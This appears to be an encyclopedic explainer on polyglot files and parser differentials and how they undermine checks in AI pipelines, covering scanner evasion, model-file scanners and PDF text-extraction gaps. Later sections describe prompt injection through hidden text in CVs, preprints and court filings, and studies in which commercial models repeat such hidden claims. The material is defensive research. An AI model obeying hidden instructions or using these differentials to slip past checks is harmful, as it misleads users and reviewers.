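# Polyglot Inputs and Parser Differentials in AI Pipelines

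## What does it mean for one input to have two readings?

Polyglot inputs and parser differentials are two ways in which one piece of data can mean different things to different programs. Both are old subjects in computer security, and they matter to artificial intelligence because a language model rarely receives a user's file unchanged. A chain of separate programs converts the file, inspects it, passes it to the model and acts on the model's output, and each program interprets the data independently. When one program performs a safety check and another takes the action, the check is useful only if both interpret the data the same way.

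Albertini writes in *Abusing file formats; or, Corkami, the Novella* that a file "has no intrinsic meaning", and that its type, validity and contents can all differ from one program to the next. Programs interpret even an empty file differently, and Albertini (2024) lists examples in *Fearsome File Formats*. A Unix shell runs an empty file as a script that always succeeds, and the standard command `true` used to be an empty file. The game Doom uses empty files as an index to the maps in its archives. IBM's first PC-DOS responded to an empty program by running the previous one again, because it was still in memory.

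### Parsers, polyglots and differentials

A parser is the part of a program that turns raw bytes or text into a structure the program can act on. A reading is one component's interpretation of an input after parsing it. Parsers stop at different depths, and *Generating weird files* (Albertini, 2021) distinguishes three: identifying the file type from a short signature, checking the overall structure, and parsing every element, as a program must do to display the file. A program that only looks for the signature can easily produce a different reading from one that parses every element, even when neither is broken.

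A polyglot file is valid in two or more formats. *Two New Tools that Tame the Treachery of Files*, a post by the security company Trail of Bits, gives the example of a PDF that is also a valid ZIP archive. A PDF viewer correctly opens it as a document, and an archive tool correctly lists the files inside it.

An ambiguous file has a single format, but two programs for that format read it differently. Trail of Bits gives the example of a PDF that displays different content in Adobe Acrobat and Foxit Reader. The older term for such a file is "schizophrenic file".

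A parser differential occurs when two components accept the same input but read it differently. The input doesn't have to be a file. If a message between two programs contains a very long order number, one program may keep every digit while the other stores the number as a floating-point value and loses the last few. Ali and Smith, in *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns*, start from a formal version in which both parsers accept some input *w* and build different parse trees from it. Acceptance matters because if one program reads the message and the other rejects it, the usual result is a failed request, which is annoying but puts no wrong value into effect. An accepted input may still be invalid, and Ali and Smith include cases where both parsers tolerate a malformed input but interpret it differently.

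It helps to use "polyglot" and "ambiguous" to describe a file and "differential" to describe a pair of components, though usage varies and Albertini gives "parser differentials" as another name for ambiguous files. The PDF that is also a ZIP causes no trouble in a system where every component treats it as a PDF. It produces a parser differential when an upload check accepts it as a PDF and a later component unpacks it as an archive. *Certified Splitting* (2026) traces both polyglot inputs and request smuggling, an older attack on web servers, to two implementations reading one stream differently.

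### A limit written twice

JSON is a text format that programs use to exchange structured data. A JSON object is a set of names and values inside curly brackets. This one gives the same name twice:

```
{"limit": 10, "limit": 500}
```

The governing standard, RFC 8259, *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017), doesn't settle what the limit is. It says that the names within an object "SHOULD be unique". In internet standards, SHOULD marks a recommendation and MUST marks a requirement, so an object that repeats a name goes against a recommendation but still fits the grammar. The standard also requires parsers to accept every text that fits the grammar. It calls the behaviour of software that receives repeated names "unpredictable". Many programs report only the last pair, others report an error, and some return all the pairs.

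Some parsers keep the first pair instead. JavaScript keeps the last copy of a repeated key, but Hatlen (2017), in *Use last-wins strategy for duplicate keys in JSON objects*, reported that the database MySQL kept the first and discarded the rest, and asked for it to keep the last.

Suppose a company lets software place orders, and a checking program rejects any order with a limit above 100. A second program, perhaps written by another team in another language, places the approved orders. Each program has its own JSON parser.

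| The check keeps | The ordering program keeps | The check reads | The order uses | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first copy | first copy | 10 | 10 | approved, rightly |
| first copy | last copy | 10 | 500 | approved, and the order has a limit of 500 |
| last copy | first copy | 500 | 10 | denied, though the order would have used 10 |
| last copy | last copy | 500 | 500 | denied, rightly |

When the check keeps the first copy and the ordering program keeps the last, the check correctly approves 10 but never examines the 500 that is ordered. Both programs comply with the standard. The opposite mismatch only blocks a harmless order here, but it would let the 500 through if the two numbers appeared in reverse order.

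People who wrote the standards knew about the problem by 2013. Bray learned only that year that duplicate keys were legal, and in *JSON Lesson* (2013) asked readers not to use them. In *JSON Duplicate Keys*, Crockford (2013) complained that some JavaScript programmers took SHOULD to mean "don't have to". He wished for a MUST but conceded that the change was impossible. Instead, he proposed that a parser should reject duplicates and, failing that, must take the last. The 2017 standard adopted neither rule. It describes what programs do and warns about it, so the object above is still ambiguous. Fótyék (2025), in *RFC Errata*, reported that the wording contradicts ECMA-404, a parallel JSON standard, but a reviewer rejected the report a day later.

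### When a check binds what happens next

More generally, suppose component A checks an input and component B acts on it. A's check constrains what B does only if their readings agree on every field the check uses.

If they do agree on those fields, the same check on B's reading would return the same verdict, so the approval carries over. If they disagree, the verdict may still be right for B's reading. For example, a check with a ceiling of 100 approves a limit of either 10 or 20. But this isn't guaranteed, and whoever wrote the input may have chosen it so that B's reading would fail the check. Disagreement about a field the check ignores, such as a repeated comment, doesn't affect whether the verdict holds for B's reading.

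Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz (2026), in *Oops!... I Parsed It Again*, reach the same rule for AI agents: a defence can't be relied on if it parses an agent's action differently from the component that carries it out, even when the defence is a person clicking "approve". This is a practical concern because most of the parser pairs they tested disagreed on some inputs.

Parsers need to agree on an input, but agreement isn't enough, because a check can read everything correctly and still leave out what matters. In *Trust Boundary Semantic Gaps*, Kim, Choi and Lee (2026) analysed 75 publicly reported security incidents in which an input passed a correctly working check and the receiving system then relied on something the check had never established. In the SolarWinds attack, the valid signature on a software update showed that SolarWinds had signed the file, but it could not show that the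 file came from the intended source code. Agreement among parsers about that signature would not have helped. Kim and colleagues distinguish this gap from parser bugs. It also differs from a parser differential, which can be fixed by making the two readings match, because closing this gap requires checking something more.

### The path from an upload to an action

Suppose an employee uploads an invoice and asks an AI assistant to pay it. Products include different components in different orders, but a full chain looks roughly like this.

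The upload check identifies the file's format from its name and opening bytes. Koch, Oesch and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Abuse and Detection of Polyglot Files* that upload pages and generative AI interfaces depend on this identification to decide how to handle a file safely, so a file with two valid formats is a problem for them.

The ingestion stack, the software that converts an uploaded file or fetched page into the model's input, reads the file's internal structure. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) breaks text extraction from Office documents into three decisions: which parts to include, whether to apply display rules such as number formats, and how to order text laid out in two dimensions. The standard for Office files prescribes no reading order for the text boxes on a slide, so the order depends on the extractor.

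Some of these choices are public. According to OpenAI's developer documentation page *File inputs*, its main programming interface extracts only text from Word files, leaving out embedded images and charts. From a spreadsheet, it parses up to the first 1,000 rows of each sheet. A person who scrolls to row 1,200 therefore sees data the model did not receive, even though no attacker is involved. For PDFs, OpenAI gives models that can process images both the extracted text and an image of each page, and Anthropic's *PDF support* describes the same approach for Claude models. The model then has two readings of each page, produced by different software, and they usually match.

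The filter, which inspects content before it reaches the model, reads either the text from the ingestion stack or the original file. This choice matters under the agreement rule because a filter that extracts text in its own way may inspect words the model never receives and miss words the model does receive.

The tokenizer splits the remaining text into numbered pieces called tokens, which the language model processes along with any page images. The model has no separate channel that distinguishes the user's request from other content as strictly as a parser would. This makes prompt injection possible, in which someone places instructions in content that the model is given as data, hoping it will follow them. For example, an invoice might contain an instruction for AI systems to pay a different account.

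To act, the model writes a tool call for other software to run, giving the name of a tool and its arguments. Here the call might name a payment tool and give a payee and an amount. The tool-call parser extracts the call from the model's raw output. vLLM is a program for running language models, and its *Tool Calling* documentation warns that in one common mode the model generates freely and the extracted arguments may be malformed.

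The guard, a component or person that approves or denies a tool call before it runs, reads the extracted call and compares it with a policy. The executor, the component that runs an approved call, routinely reads the arguments again. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz describe arguments that arrive as a JSON document inside a string. Gateways, software libraries, the guard and the executor may each use a different parser to read that document. Several parsers could therefore process the duplicate "limit" before any money moves.

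The audit log usually records the guard's reading of the call, so an investigator later sees what the guard approved, which may differ from what ran. The human reviewer reads the invoice as a viewer displays it, a summary in a confirmation box, or the log. The Model Context Protocol, a standard that connects AI agents to tools, says that a human "SHOULD" always be able to deny a tool call. A person in that position is a guard whose parser is the software that draws the confirmation box.

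The chain also loops. The tool's output goes back to the model as new content, and much of the same work begins again.

### Neighbouring problems

An ordinary parser bug can do harm within a single program, for instance by crashing it. If a guard and an executor share a library with a bug, both arrive at the same wrong call, so the guard's verdict does apply to what runs. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz leave that case out of their study for this reason. A parser differential may involve no bug at all, as with the two JSON parsers that keep different copies. The categories do overlap, since Ali and Smith count programming mistakes as one cause of differentials, alongside vague specifications and differences in how programs convert data to a canonical form (a single agreed way to write a given value). A team can test its own component thoroughly and still miss a differential, because the fault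 exists only in the combination of components.

Prompt injection in visible text is a different failure from a parser differential. If a web page contains a visible instruction for AI systems to recommend a certain product, the person, the filter and the model all receive the same words, and the problem is that the model obeys them. Li gives an example of a differential with no injection. A budget spreadsheet stores a total of 1,000,000 with a number format that shows figures in thousands, so Excel displays $1,000, while widely used extractors pass the stored 1,000,000 to the model. The model does exactly what the user asked, but with a number the user never saw. An attacker can also combine the two by using a differential to hide an instruction where only the model's side of the pipeline will pick it up, and the harm then comes from the model obeying it.

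A web server can also send one page to a person's browser and another to an AI company's crawler. As with a parser differential, the person sees one thing while the model receives another, but here there are two inputs, and each may have only one reading. Saving one response and giving it to both programs distinguishes the two cases. If the programs then agree, the server caused the disagreement, and fetching the page once and sharing the copy fixes it. If they still disagree on identical bytes, the disagreement is a parser differential, which fetching once won't fix.

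## What has research on files and network protocols found about double readings?

Researchers had found double readings in web software by 2000, and by 2012 they were using them to get viruses past every antivirus scanner they tried. This research came before anyone connected language models to file uploads, but the causes it identified still apply, including the way programs recognise a file's format.

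### Why one file can fit two formats

Most file formats have a signature, a short run of bytes that identifies the format. A Windows program, for example, must begin with the letters "MZ". If every format required its own signature at the start, no file could be valid in two formats, because one position can't hold two different values.

Many formats can be read even when other data comes first in the file. *Where the Polyglots Are* (Koch, Dixon and colleagues, 2024) describes several. A ZIP reader finds the archive's table of contents by searching from the end of the file. A RAR reader starts at the front but skips unfamiliar content until it reaches a RAR header. The interpreter for PHP, a language for web servers, skips invalid characters until PHP code begins. Windows is similarly tolerant when it opens HTML Applications (HTA files), which are web pages that run as desktop software without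 a browser's usual restrictions.

A format can also leave room for a second file. Some programs ignore data after the content they need. Image formats often allow comments that viewers don't display, and some formats contain padding whose value no program checks.

Albertini sorted polyglots into four types by where the second file sits. In a stack, it follows the first file. In a parasite, it sits inside a comment in the first file. In a cavity, it occupies padding in the first file. In a zipper, each file sits inside the other's comments. Zippers and cavities are uncommon because few pairs of formats allow them. Among the common formats that Koch and colleagues tried, only the medical image format DICOM produced zippers, and only ISO disk images produced cavities.

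Some flexibility in file formats is useful. In 2019, Clunie proposed files that are both DICOM and TIFF images, to keep older software working during a move to DICOM. Koch and colleagues considered requiring every format to put its signature at the same position, but concluded that this would break too many existing ZIP and DICOM files.

Double readings can enable fraud as well as deliver malware. Koch and colleagues describe an attack that Popescu demonstrated in 2012 with a file that was both a PDF and a TIFF image. The victim opens the PDF, sees a bank transfer for the agreed amount and signs the file digitally. The attacker then changes only the file's extension, and the bank's computer opens the same bytes as a TIFF that shows a larger amount. The signature is still valid because it covers the unchanged bytes, not the reading the victim approved.

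### How virus scanners misread files

In *Abusing File Processing in Malware Detectors for Fun and Profit* (2012), Jana and Shmatikov reported 45 ways to get a known virus past a scanner without altering the virus. They took infected files that the scanners recognised and changed only the surrounding metadata. An attack counted as a success if the scanner no longer detected the virus and the receiving application could still open the file or run the program. All 36 scanners failed some of these tests.

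Some attacks made the scanner mistake the file's type. The open-source scanner ClamAV compared the start of a file with a list of signatures and stopped at the first match, so a file could match one entry but belong to a type further down the list. Jana and Shmatikov found 12 pairs of types for which this worked. Mistaking the type matters because a scanner unpacks each type differently and, to save time, may search only for viruses that affect that type.

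In other attacks the scanner misread the file's structure. One test file was a TAR archive followed by a ZIP archive containing a virus, and 20 of the 36 scanners missed the virus. That figure applies only to this combination, though Koch and colleagues later quoted it as a result about polyglots in general.

The worst result came from a plain TAR archive, which isn't a polyglot. Only one of the 36 scanners caught the virus inside it. One header gave a false length for the first file in the archive. The standard `tar` program detected a bad checksum, skipped that header and extracted the infected file that came next. Most scanners ignored checksums because a damaged archive can still contain a virus. They used the false length, jumped past the start of the infected file and missed it.

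Jana and Shmatikov explain why a better parser, the obvious remedy, is so hard to write. The scanner has to match the applications that will eventually open the file, including their bugs, but those applications parse files in contradictory ways and change between versions. Even after years of work on compatibility, hundreds of differences remained between how OpenOffice and Microsoft Office read files. A filter that extracts text from documents separately from the ingestion stack has the same problem, though it only has to match one other program.

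Newer products showed the same weakness in later tests. According to Koch and colleagues, Bridges and colleagues gave four commercial detection tools 199 malicious files that were both JPEG images and Java archives, and the tools detected none of them. The tools probably examined the files only as images, but the study couldn't confirm this.

Gmail uses a neural network called Magika to help choose a specialised scanner for each attachment. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) tested a version that identified a file's type from three 512-byte samples, taken from its beginning, middle and end. Changing 13 bytes made it choose the wrong type in 90% of cases. Google has since deployed a hardened version, and a well-resourced attacker had to change 50 bytes to fool it 20% of the time.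 Most of the experiments measured only whether the network chose the wrong type, but Nasr and colleagues also worked with Gmail's engineers to show that some malware could get through the whole system.

### Polyglots in real attacks

Koch and colleagues searched public security reports between November 2022 and January 2023 to find out whether criminals and spies use polyglots. They used the terms "polyglot", "combined" and "contained", then checked the results by hand because many reports describe a polyglot without using the word. They excluded images that merely carried encrypted instructions, since only the malware could interpret those.

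Researchers found 15 attack chains, sequences of steps that lead to a compromised computer, and collected 30 different polyglot files from malware databases. Half of the files hide an HTML Application (HTA), and another ten hide a PHP script. In 16 of the 30, the visible format is an image. A web server that accepts pictures may store such a file, and its log may later show only that a visitor opened a picture when the visitor ran the script.

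The banking malware IcedID used a Windows help file that was also an HTML application (HTA). When the victim opened the file, the help viewer displayed a harmless window. In the background, the file reopened itself as an HTA, and the hidden HTA code launched the malware. Two other malware families, Batloader and Zloader, put an HTA inside the signature area of a signed Windows program. Windows ignored that area when it checked the signature, so the program still appeared to come unaltered from its developer. Microsoft created a stricter check but left it off by default.

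The survey searched published reports, so it could only find polyglots that somebody had caught and written about. It shows that well-known groups use them, but it can't measure how common they are. *A dangerous matryoshka* (2026), a post by the security vendor Kaspersky, describes them as increasingly frequent in recent years. One of its examples, which resembles the IcedID case, is a Windows library with an HTML page attached to the end. A shortcut opened the file twice, once in the browser as a decoy and once as a program.

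The warning mentioned earlier about generative AI upload pages comes from the 2025 version of this survey by Koch and colleagues. However, all 30 samples are conventional malware, and none of the listed attacks targeted an AI service.

### Three disagreements between networked programs

Network protocols have the same problem even when everyone agrees on the format. The best-known example is HTTP request smuggling. Websites often have a proxy, a server that receives requests and forwards them to the back-end server that answers them. The proxy may send many users' requests over one connection, so both servers must place the end of each request at the same point.

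An HTTP/1.1 request can mark the end of its body in two ways. A Content-Length header gives the number of bytes in the body. Chunked encoding divides the body into pieces, each preceded by its size, and marks the end with a piece of size zero. If a request uses both methods and the proxy and back end follow different ones, the back end may treat the last part of one request as the beginning of another. The proxy won't have checked that second request, because it read those bytes as part of the first request's body. The current standard, RFC 9112, gives chunked encoding priority. It also allows a server to reject such a message, and requires the server to close the connection after responding. These rules haven't ended the problem. Kettle's *Top 10 web hacking techniques of 2025* lists his own talk on these attacks, *HTTP/1.1 Must Die*, among the year's finalists.

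XML signature wrapping is an attack on signed messages, such as a statement from one website to another that a user has logged in. The signature covers one element of an XML document and refers to it by an identifier. The verifier follows the identifier to the signed element and correctly reports that the signature is valid. The application then looks for the login statement separately, perhaps by taking the first element with the right name. An attacker can move the signed element somewhere the verifier will still find it and put a forged statement where the application looks. Both programs may parse the document identically and differ only in which part they treat as the message. The application can prevent the attack by using the exact element that the verifier checked instead of searching for it again.

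The database CouchDB had a flaw with repeated JSON keys, like the two order limits described earlier. It used one JSON parser written in JavaScript and another written in Erlang. A new user's record contained a "roles" key that listed the user's privileges, and ordinary users weren't allowed to assign themselves any. If the key appeared twice, CouchDB used the second copy to decide whether to accept the record, then used the first to decide what the new user could do. Anyone able to submit a record could therefore become an administrator. According to Apache CouchDB's *CVE-2017-12635* (2017), the developers changed the Erlang parser to keep the last copy, as the JavaScript one did. Making the parsers agree closed the hole without the need to reject duplicate keys.

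### One YAML file, three languages

YAML is a text format for configuration files, with many more features than JSON. In the 2025 talk *Parser Differentials*, Joern Schneeweisz (joernchen), a security engineer at the software company GitLab, used YAML to show how parsers for a single format can read the same input differently. Conference Intel's summary of the talk, also titled *Parser Differentials*, describes a YAML file in which programs written in Go, Python and Ruby each find a different value for the same key. Schneeweisz argued that such differences are worth collecting before anyone knows where they will be useful, because the same pair of parsers may turn up in many products.

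GitLab's own software had contained such a pair. One feature created a programming workspace from a YAML file, which was not allowed to inherit settings from a "parent" file. Ruby code checked that the "parent" key was absent, then passed the original YAML to a Go program that parsed it again. GitLab's *Devfile parser arbitrary file write* explains that someone could write a YAML file in which the Go program found a "parent" key that the Ruby code had missed.

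The Go program then fetched the parent file, and a separate bug there allowed an attacker to write files elsewhere on the server. SC Media's *2nd critical GitLab patch of 2024 fixes arbitrary file writing bug* (2024) gives the flaw's severity as 9.9 out of 10. The attacker could reach the second bug only because the Ruby check had failed. Writing out the structure that Ruby had checked, and passing that to the Go program, would have avoided the disagreement about that key.

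GitLab's parsers weren't unusual in disagreeing. *Differential Testing of YAML Parsers*, a master's thesis from Paderborn University, compared 16 parsers in 10 languages on 1,000 generated files. Depending on the comparison, the parsers gave different meanings to between 28.9% and 41.1% of the cases that could be converted to a common form. Generated files contain more odd features than everyday configuration files, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower, but an attacker can use those features deliberately. Trail of Bits' *Unexpected security footguns in Go's parsers* (2025) reports that the company has repeatedly bypassed login and permission checks in clients' systems through surprising behaviour in Go's JSON, XML and YAML parsers.

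### Where the disagreements come from

Ali and Smith traced 18 known differentials to eight kinds of cause. The table gives one case for each.

| Cause | Case | How the readings differed |
|---|---|---|
| Programming mistake | Android app packages | The verifier read a large length as a negative number, so it checked different bytes from those the installer extracted. |
| Unclear end of a field | Internet Explorer, 2003 | The address bar stopped at a special character, but the part that fetched the page read on and went to another site. |
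| Error carried from one format into another | Zoom chat | Two programs split an invalid character differently, so one found a single XML message and the other found two. |
| Different canonical forms | F5 network equipment | The proxy kept text after a semicolon in a web address, and the back end removed it. |
| Meaning that one side ignores | GitLab's web proxy | The back end obeyed a header that changed the type of request, and the proxy took no notice of it. |
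| Repeated names | Android app packages | Android verified one of two files with the same name and installed the other. |
| Misleading display | PDF attachments, 2022 | An attachment's filename made a confirmation prompt look like a statement that the file was verified. |
| Unclear specification | Email addresses | Developers disagreed on whether a host name may contain an underscore, which depends on three separate standards. |

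Ali and Smith chose cases whose cause they could establish from public information, so the list doesn't indicate which causes are most common. Several cases have more than one cause. The PDF prompt shows that a person who approves an action can misread it too, even if every program has parsed the file correctly.

Researchers in language-theoretic security, or LangSec, treat a program's valid inputs as a formal language, defined by a grammar, and hold that a parser should accept exactly that language. In an interview published by USENIX (2020), the LangSec researcher Sergey Bratus said that designers naturally assume all the parsers in a system interpret messages the same way. A vulnerability is likely wherever that assumption is false.

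For some formats, nobody can check the assumption with certainty. An algorithm can decide whether two grammars accept exactly the same inputs if both are deterministic context-free grammars, a fairly simple class. Beyond that class, no algorithm can answer the question in every case. Sassaman and colleagues, whose work Ali and Smith build on, therefore urged designers to keep their formats within that class.

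Two parsers that accept the same inputs can still have a differential. Suppose two grammars for arithmetic both accept `8 - 3 - 2`. One groups it as (8 - 3) - 2, which gives 3, and the other as 8 - (3 - 2), which gives 7. Grammars are "weakly equivalent" if they accept the same expressions, and "strongly equivalent" only if they also group every expression the same way.

Ali and Smith point to a 1968 result that an algorithm can decide strong equivalence for all context-free grammars, even though no algorithm can decide weak equivalence for all of them. The method adds brackets around whatever each grammar rule produces, so the grouping becomes part of the text. The two readings above then become different strings, and the bracketed grammars are simple enough for an algorithm to compare.

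This would be a complete solution if real parsers came with grammars, but most don't. Programmers often scatter input checks throughout a program, and Ali and Smith found one parser that just ran the text-search tool `grep`. Comparing groupings would also have missed the GitLab proxy case, where both servers could read the same headers but only one acted on the header that mattered.

LangSec explains more convincingly why loose specifications and tolerant parsers cause trouble. When a specification leaves a behaviour open, each programmer has to choose one. When a parser accepts invalid input, the programmer has to choose what that input means, because the specification doesn't define it. Two programmers working separately will sometimes choose differently.

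### Model files and the scanners that check them

Machine-learning models also come as files, and a company that downloads one may scan it before use. PyTorch, a widely used library for building and running models, normally saves a model as a ZIP archive containing a "pickle", a file that stores Python objects and can run code when loaded. PickleScan, an open-source scanner, searches pickles for dangerous function calls without running them.

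PickleScan and PyTorch used different software to read the model's ZIP archive. A ZIP file records each item's name twice, once beside the data and once in the table of contents. According to the vulnerability record CVE-2025-1944, PickleScan stopped with an error if the two names differed, while PyTorch loaded the model anyway. A related record, CVE-2025-1945, describes a similar difference in how the two programs handled settings in the ZIP headers. PickleScan 0.0.23 fixed both problems by making its ZIP reader more tolerant.

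Checksums caused another mismatch, CVE-2025-10156, which PickleScan fixed in version 0.0.31. PickleScan stopped scanning an archive if it had a wrong checksum, while PyTorch ignored the error. In the 2012 TAR attack, the scanners ignored the checksum and the extracting program used it. A scanner can therefore fail by being either stricter or looser than the program it protects. Being stricter is harmless if a failed scan blocks the file, but dangerous if the surrounding system treats a failed scan as a clean result.

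Attackers have used this kind of mismatch on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious models there whose pickles were broken partway through. Python runs a pickle's instructions one at a time, so it ran the harmful ones before reaching the break. PickleScan tried to validate the whole pickle first and returned an error without flagging the danger. Its developers changed it to examine broken pickles too.

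The newer safetensors format stores no code, only a model's numbers and a JSON header that describes them. A security review in 2023 found that missing checks had allowed polyglot files, and the developers added those checks. The header must now account for every byte of the data, which leaves no gap for a second file. The format also forbids duplicate keys in the header, although some parsers may not enforce that rule, according to its documentation.

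## Can a document or web page show a person one text and the model another?

It can, even when every program involved works as designed. A PDF stores a page's appearance separately from the text that programs copy out of it, and the format doesn't require the two to match. On a web page, the font determines which shape the browser draws for each character, and that shape can be a different letter. Someone who asks an AI assistant about a document or page sees the displayed version, while the model often receives only the underlying text.

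### Two paths through a PDF

A PDF page is mostly a list of drawing instructions. The file places a word by giving a position, a font and a series of numbers called character codes. The font holds an outline, or glyph, for each code, and the viewer draws those outlines without needing to identify the letters. If a font stores the shape of an "R" under code 1, code 1 puts an "R" on the page.

A program that extracts text needs to know the letters, which it finds in other parts of the file. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) describes the usual order. The program first looks for the font's ToUnicode map, a table that gives the letter for each code. If the font has no such map, the program tries to infer the letters from the names of the outlines. As a last resort, it treats each code as a Unicode number, which is the standard number for a character. Programs carry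 out the later steps differently, so one font can yield several versions of the text.

A document can also use a feature called ActualText to attach replacement text to a whole passage. A publisher might use it to supply the plain letter for an ornate capital. Some extractors return the replacement text, and others ignore it.

The separation exists for good reasons. Many PDFs contain fonts that number their characters in their own way, and the extra tables let people search those documents, copy from them and listen to them with a screen reader. Scans need a separate text layer even more, because a scan is only a picture. Optical character recognition (OCR) software identifies the letters and, as OneOffTech explains, adds them on top as transparent text. All the text a program can extract from such a scan is therefore invisible. This caused little trouble when people mainly used the text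 for searching and copying. The PDF standard predates language models, and Liu and Ming point out that it never required a page's text to match its appearance.

A document can show a person one text and a model another by accident. The DAISY Consortium's *Can a Vision LLM Faithfully Transcribe Two Million Words?* describes a PDF with a faulty ToUnicode map that turned capital V, I and X into lower-case letters in about 175 places. The page showed "COVID-19", but two unrelated text-extraction programs returned "COvID-19". Programs that worked from an image of the page read it correctly.

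### When a difference matters

A lower-case "v" is unlikely to mislead anyone, so Liu and Ming needed a way to separate trivial differences from serious ones. They compare the claims a person can see in a document D, written V(D), with the claims in the text that an extractor e returns, written Xₑ(D). They then define two properties:

- **Soundness:** Xₑ(D) contains no material claim that is absent from V(D) or contradicts it.
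- **Completeness:** Xₑ(D) leaves out nothing from V(D) whose absence would change the outcome of the task.

A claim is material if adding, removing or contradicting it would change the correct summary or answer. If an invoice shows a total of $100 but its extracted text gives $900, the extraction is unsound. If the text also omits a late fee shown on the invoice, the extraction is incomplete for anyone asking about fees, though it may be good enough for someone who only wants the supplier's address.

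### Twenty-five gaps in four families

Liu and Ming ran many programs on systematically varied files and found 25 "extraction gaps", which are ways that a page and its extracted text can differ. Some gaps use features that the standard allows, while others depend on incomplete files that viewers accept.

Three of the gaps are semantic overrides. The page shows one set of letters, but the file uses the ToUnicode map or ActualText to declare that they represent different ones. An extractor that follows this declaration complies with the standard.

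Hidden text is the largest family, with 11 gaps. The words are in the file, but the viewer draws them white on white, makes them transparent, shrinks them to almost nothing, covers them or places them beyond the edge of the page. Many extractors collect text without checking whether a reader could see it.

Three more gaps concern reading order. A PDF can draw the pieces of a page in any sequence, because each piece has its own coordinates. Suppose a price list has "Basic" and "Premium" in the left column and "$10" and "$50" in the right. A person reads across and sees which price belongs to which plan. An extractor that follows the drawing order may return "Basic Premium $10 $50", which contains every word but no longer shows which price goes with which plan.

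The remaining eight gaps involve font decoding. The font lacks information that an extractor needs, so the extractor has to guess. In one test, the page displays "ABC" and some programs return "CAB". In another, some programs return Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters for a page of plain English letters.

Only the hidden-text family contains words that a reader can't see, so a filter that removes invisible text has no effect on the other 14 gaps.

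Liu and Ming tested 16 PDF processing stacks. Ten of them can both display a page and extract its text, so Liu and Ming compared each program's extracted text with its own display. None of the ten passed on all 25 files. Adobe Acrobat did best, with mismatches on nine, and the open-source engine Pdfium did worst, with 22. Acrobat's count slightly understates its failures because it exported no text from several of the font tests, and Liu and Ming counted those cases separately.

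The other six stacks only supply text to later software. LlamaParse, a commercial tool built for AI systems, had the fewest gaps, with 10, and the general-purpose library PyPDF had the most, with 20. All six returned the false letters from a misleading ToUnicode map. None used ActualText, which caused errors in half of the programs in the first group, so a document that affects one program can be harmless in another.

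### What the models repeated

A wrong extraction matters only if the model uses it. In March 2026, Liu and Ming sent test documents to seven commercial services through their APIs. Four of the models came from American companies (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.2) and three from Chinese companies (GLM-5.1, Qwen-Long and Kimi K2.6).

The test used ordinary requests, some for a short summary of a news story and others for a detail such as a review code. The false text made claims but gave no instructions, so a model could answer incorrectly without following an injected instruction. The test therefore differs from prompt injection, although an attacker could also use the same gaps to deliver instructions.

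Each service received each document ten times, and a gap counted as exposed if the false claim appeared in at least one answer. The number of exposed gaps, out of 25, ranged from 12 for Gemini 3 to 21 for GPT-5.4.

Counting one failure in ten attempts as exposure is a generous definition, but a stricter one would have changed the results little. In the summary tests, 65 of the 69 combinations of gap and service that produced a false claim did so in at least eight of the ten attempts. In the question tests, 96 of 100 did. Liu and Ming also sent 1,260 control requests with the trick removed from every document, and none of the answers contained the false claim.

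The services failed on different types of gap. Gemini 3 was vulnerable to 10 of the 11 hidden-text gaps but none of the font-decoding ones. Qwen-Long was vulnerable to all three reading-order gaps, which suggests its extractor reads text in the order it is drawn.

### The same model behind different software

These patterns suggest that the ingestion stack is the main cause. Liu and Ming tested this by keeping the model the same and changing how documents reached it. The table shows how many of the 25 gaps were exposed for one-page documents.

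| Model | Developer's own interface | Through a cloud provider | Web chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21 | 17 (Microsoft Azure) | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 15 (Amazon Bedrock) | 19 |
| Grok 4.2 | 17 | – | 18 |
| Gemini 3 | 12 | – | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 14 | – | 14 |

Gemini 3 changed the most, from 12 exposed gaps to none when the same company's web chat handled the file. Sonnet 4.6 had more exposed gaps in web chat, and neither result was predictable from the model's name.

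Switching between models from the same vendor often made no difference. Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 differ a good deal in ability, but all three were exposed to the same 15 gaps. GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 both had 21. GPT-5.5 had 18, because it no longer repeated text that was off the page, nearly zero in size or squashed to zero height. Azure's version of GPT-5.4 had stopped repeating the same three kinds, along with one reading-order case. Liu and Ming attribute both improvements to changes in the ingestion software. They couldn't inspect either service, but it would be odd for a more capable model to become immune to only those tricks.

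Running a model on one's own computer didn't help either. Ollama and LM Studio, two desktop applications for local models, extract text from a PDF before the model receives anything. The false text reached the model's input for 16 gaps in Ollama and 17 in LM Studio. Both applications ignored ActualText, so false text placed there didn't reach the model.

Liu and Ming reported their findings to all seven vendors and say discussions are ongoing. The figures for any one service may already be out of date, because a vendor can replace its extraction software without changing the model's name.

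### Hidden instructions in real documents

People have been using the simplest of these gaps for years. Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, collected 113 documents from the web that contained hidden prompts for language models, including 65 CVs and 42 academic preprints. In most of the CVs, the hidden prompt was a request to recommend hiring the candidate. One preprint contained a hidden instruction for any AI reviewer to include a particular phrase, so that its authors could tell whether a human reviewer had delegated the review to an AI.

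*prompt injection*, Masnick and Moody's collection of stories on the news site Techdirt, includes an August 2026 case in which a plaintiff without a lawyer hid prompt injections in court filings, then hid more after they were discovered. A year earlier, Louisiana judge Scott Schlegel had warned that an AI tool summarising a legal brief reads the whole text layer, including words that a judge never sees.

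A filter could look for such instructions in either the original PDF or the text the model receives, but both options have drawbacks. In the PDF, it can detect white text on a white background, but the words it extracts may differ from the model's. Checking the model's text avoids this mismatch, but that text no longer shows which words were invisible.

*CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) introduces a benchmark to measure how much that lost evidence matters. It contains 29,322 PDFs made from 4,983 base documents, such as invoices, memos and course handouts. Of these, 9,774 contain a hidden instruction. The other 19,548 are harmless, and many of them are matched copies of the documents used for the attacks. The matching is meant to stop a detector from succeeding by recognising a template or a trace of the editing software. All versions of a base document also stay together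 in either the training set or the test set.

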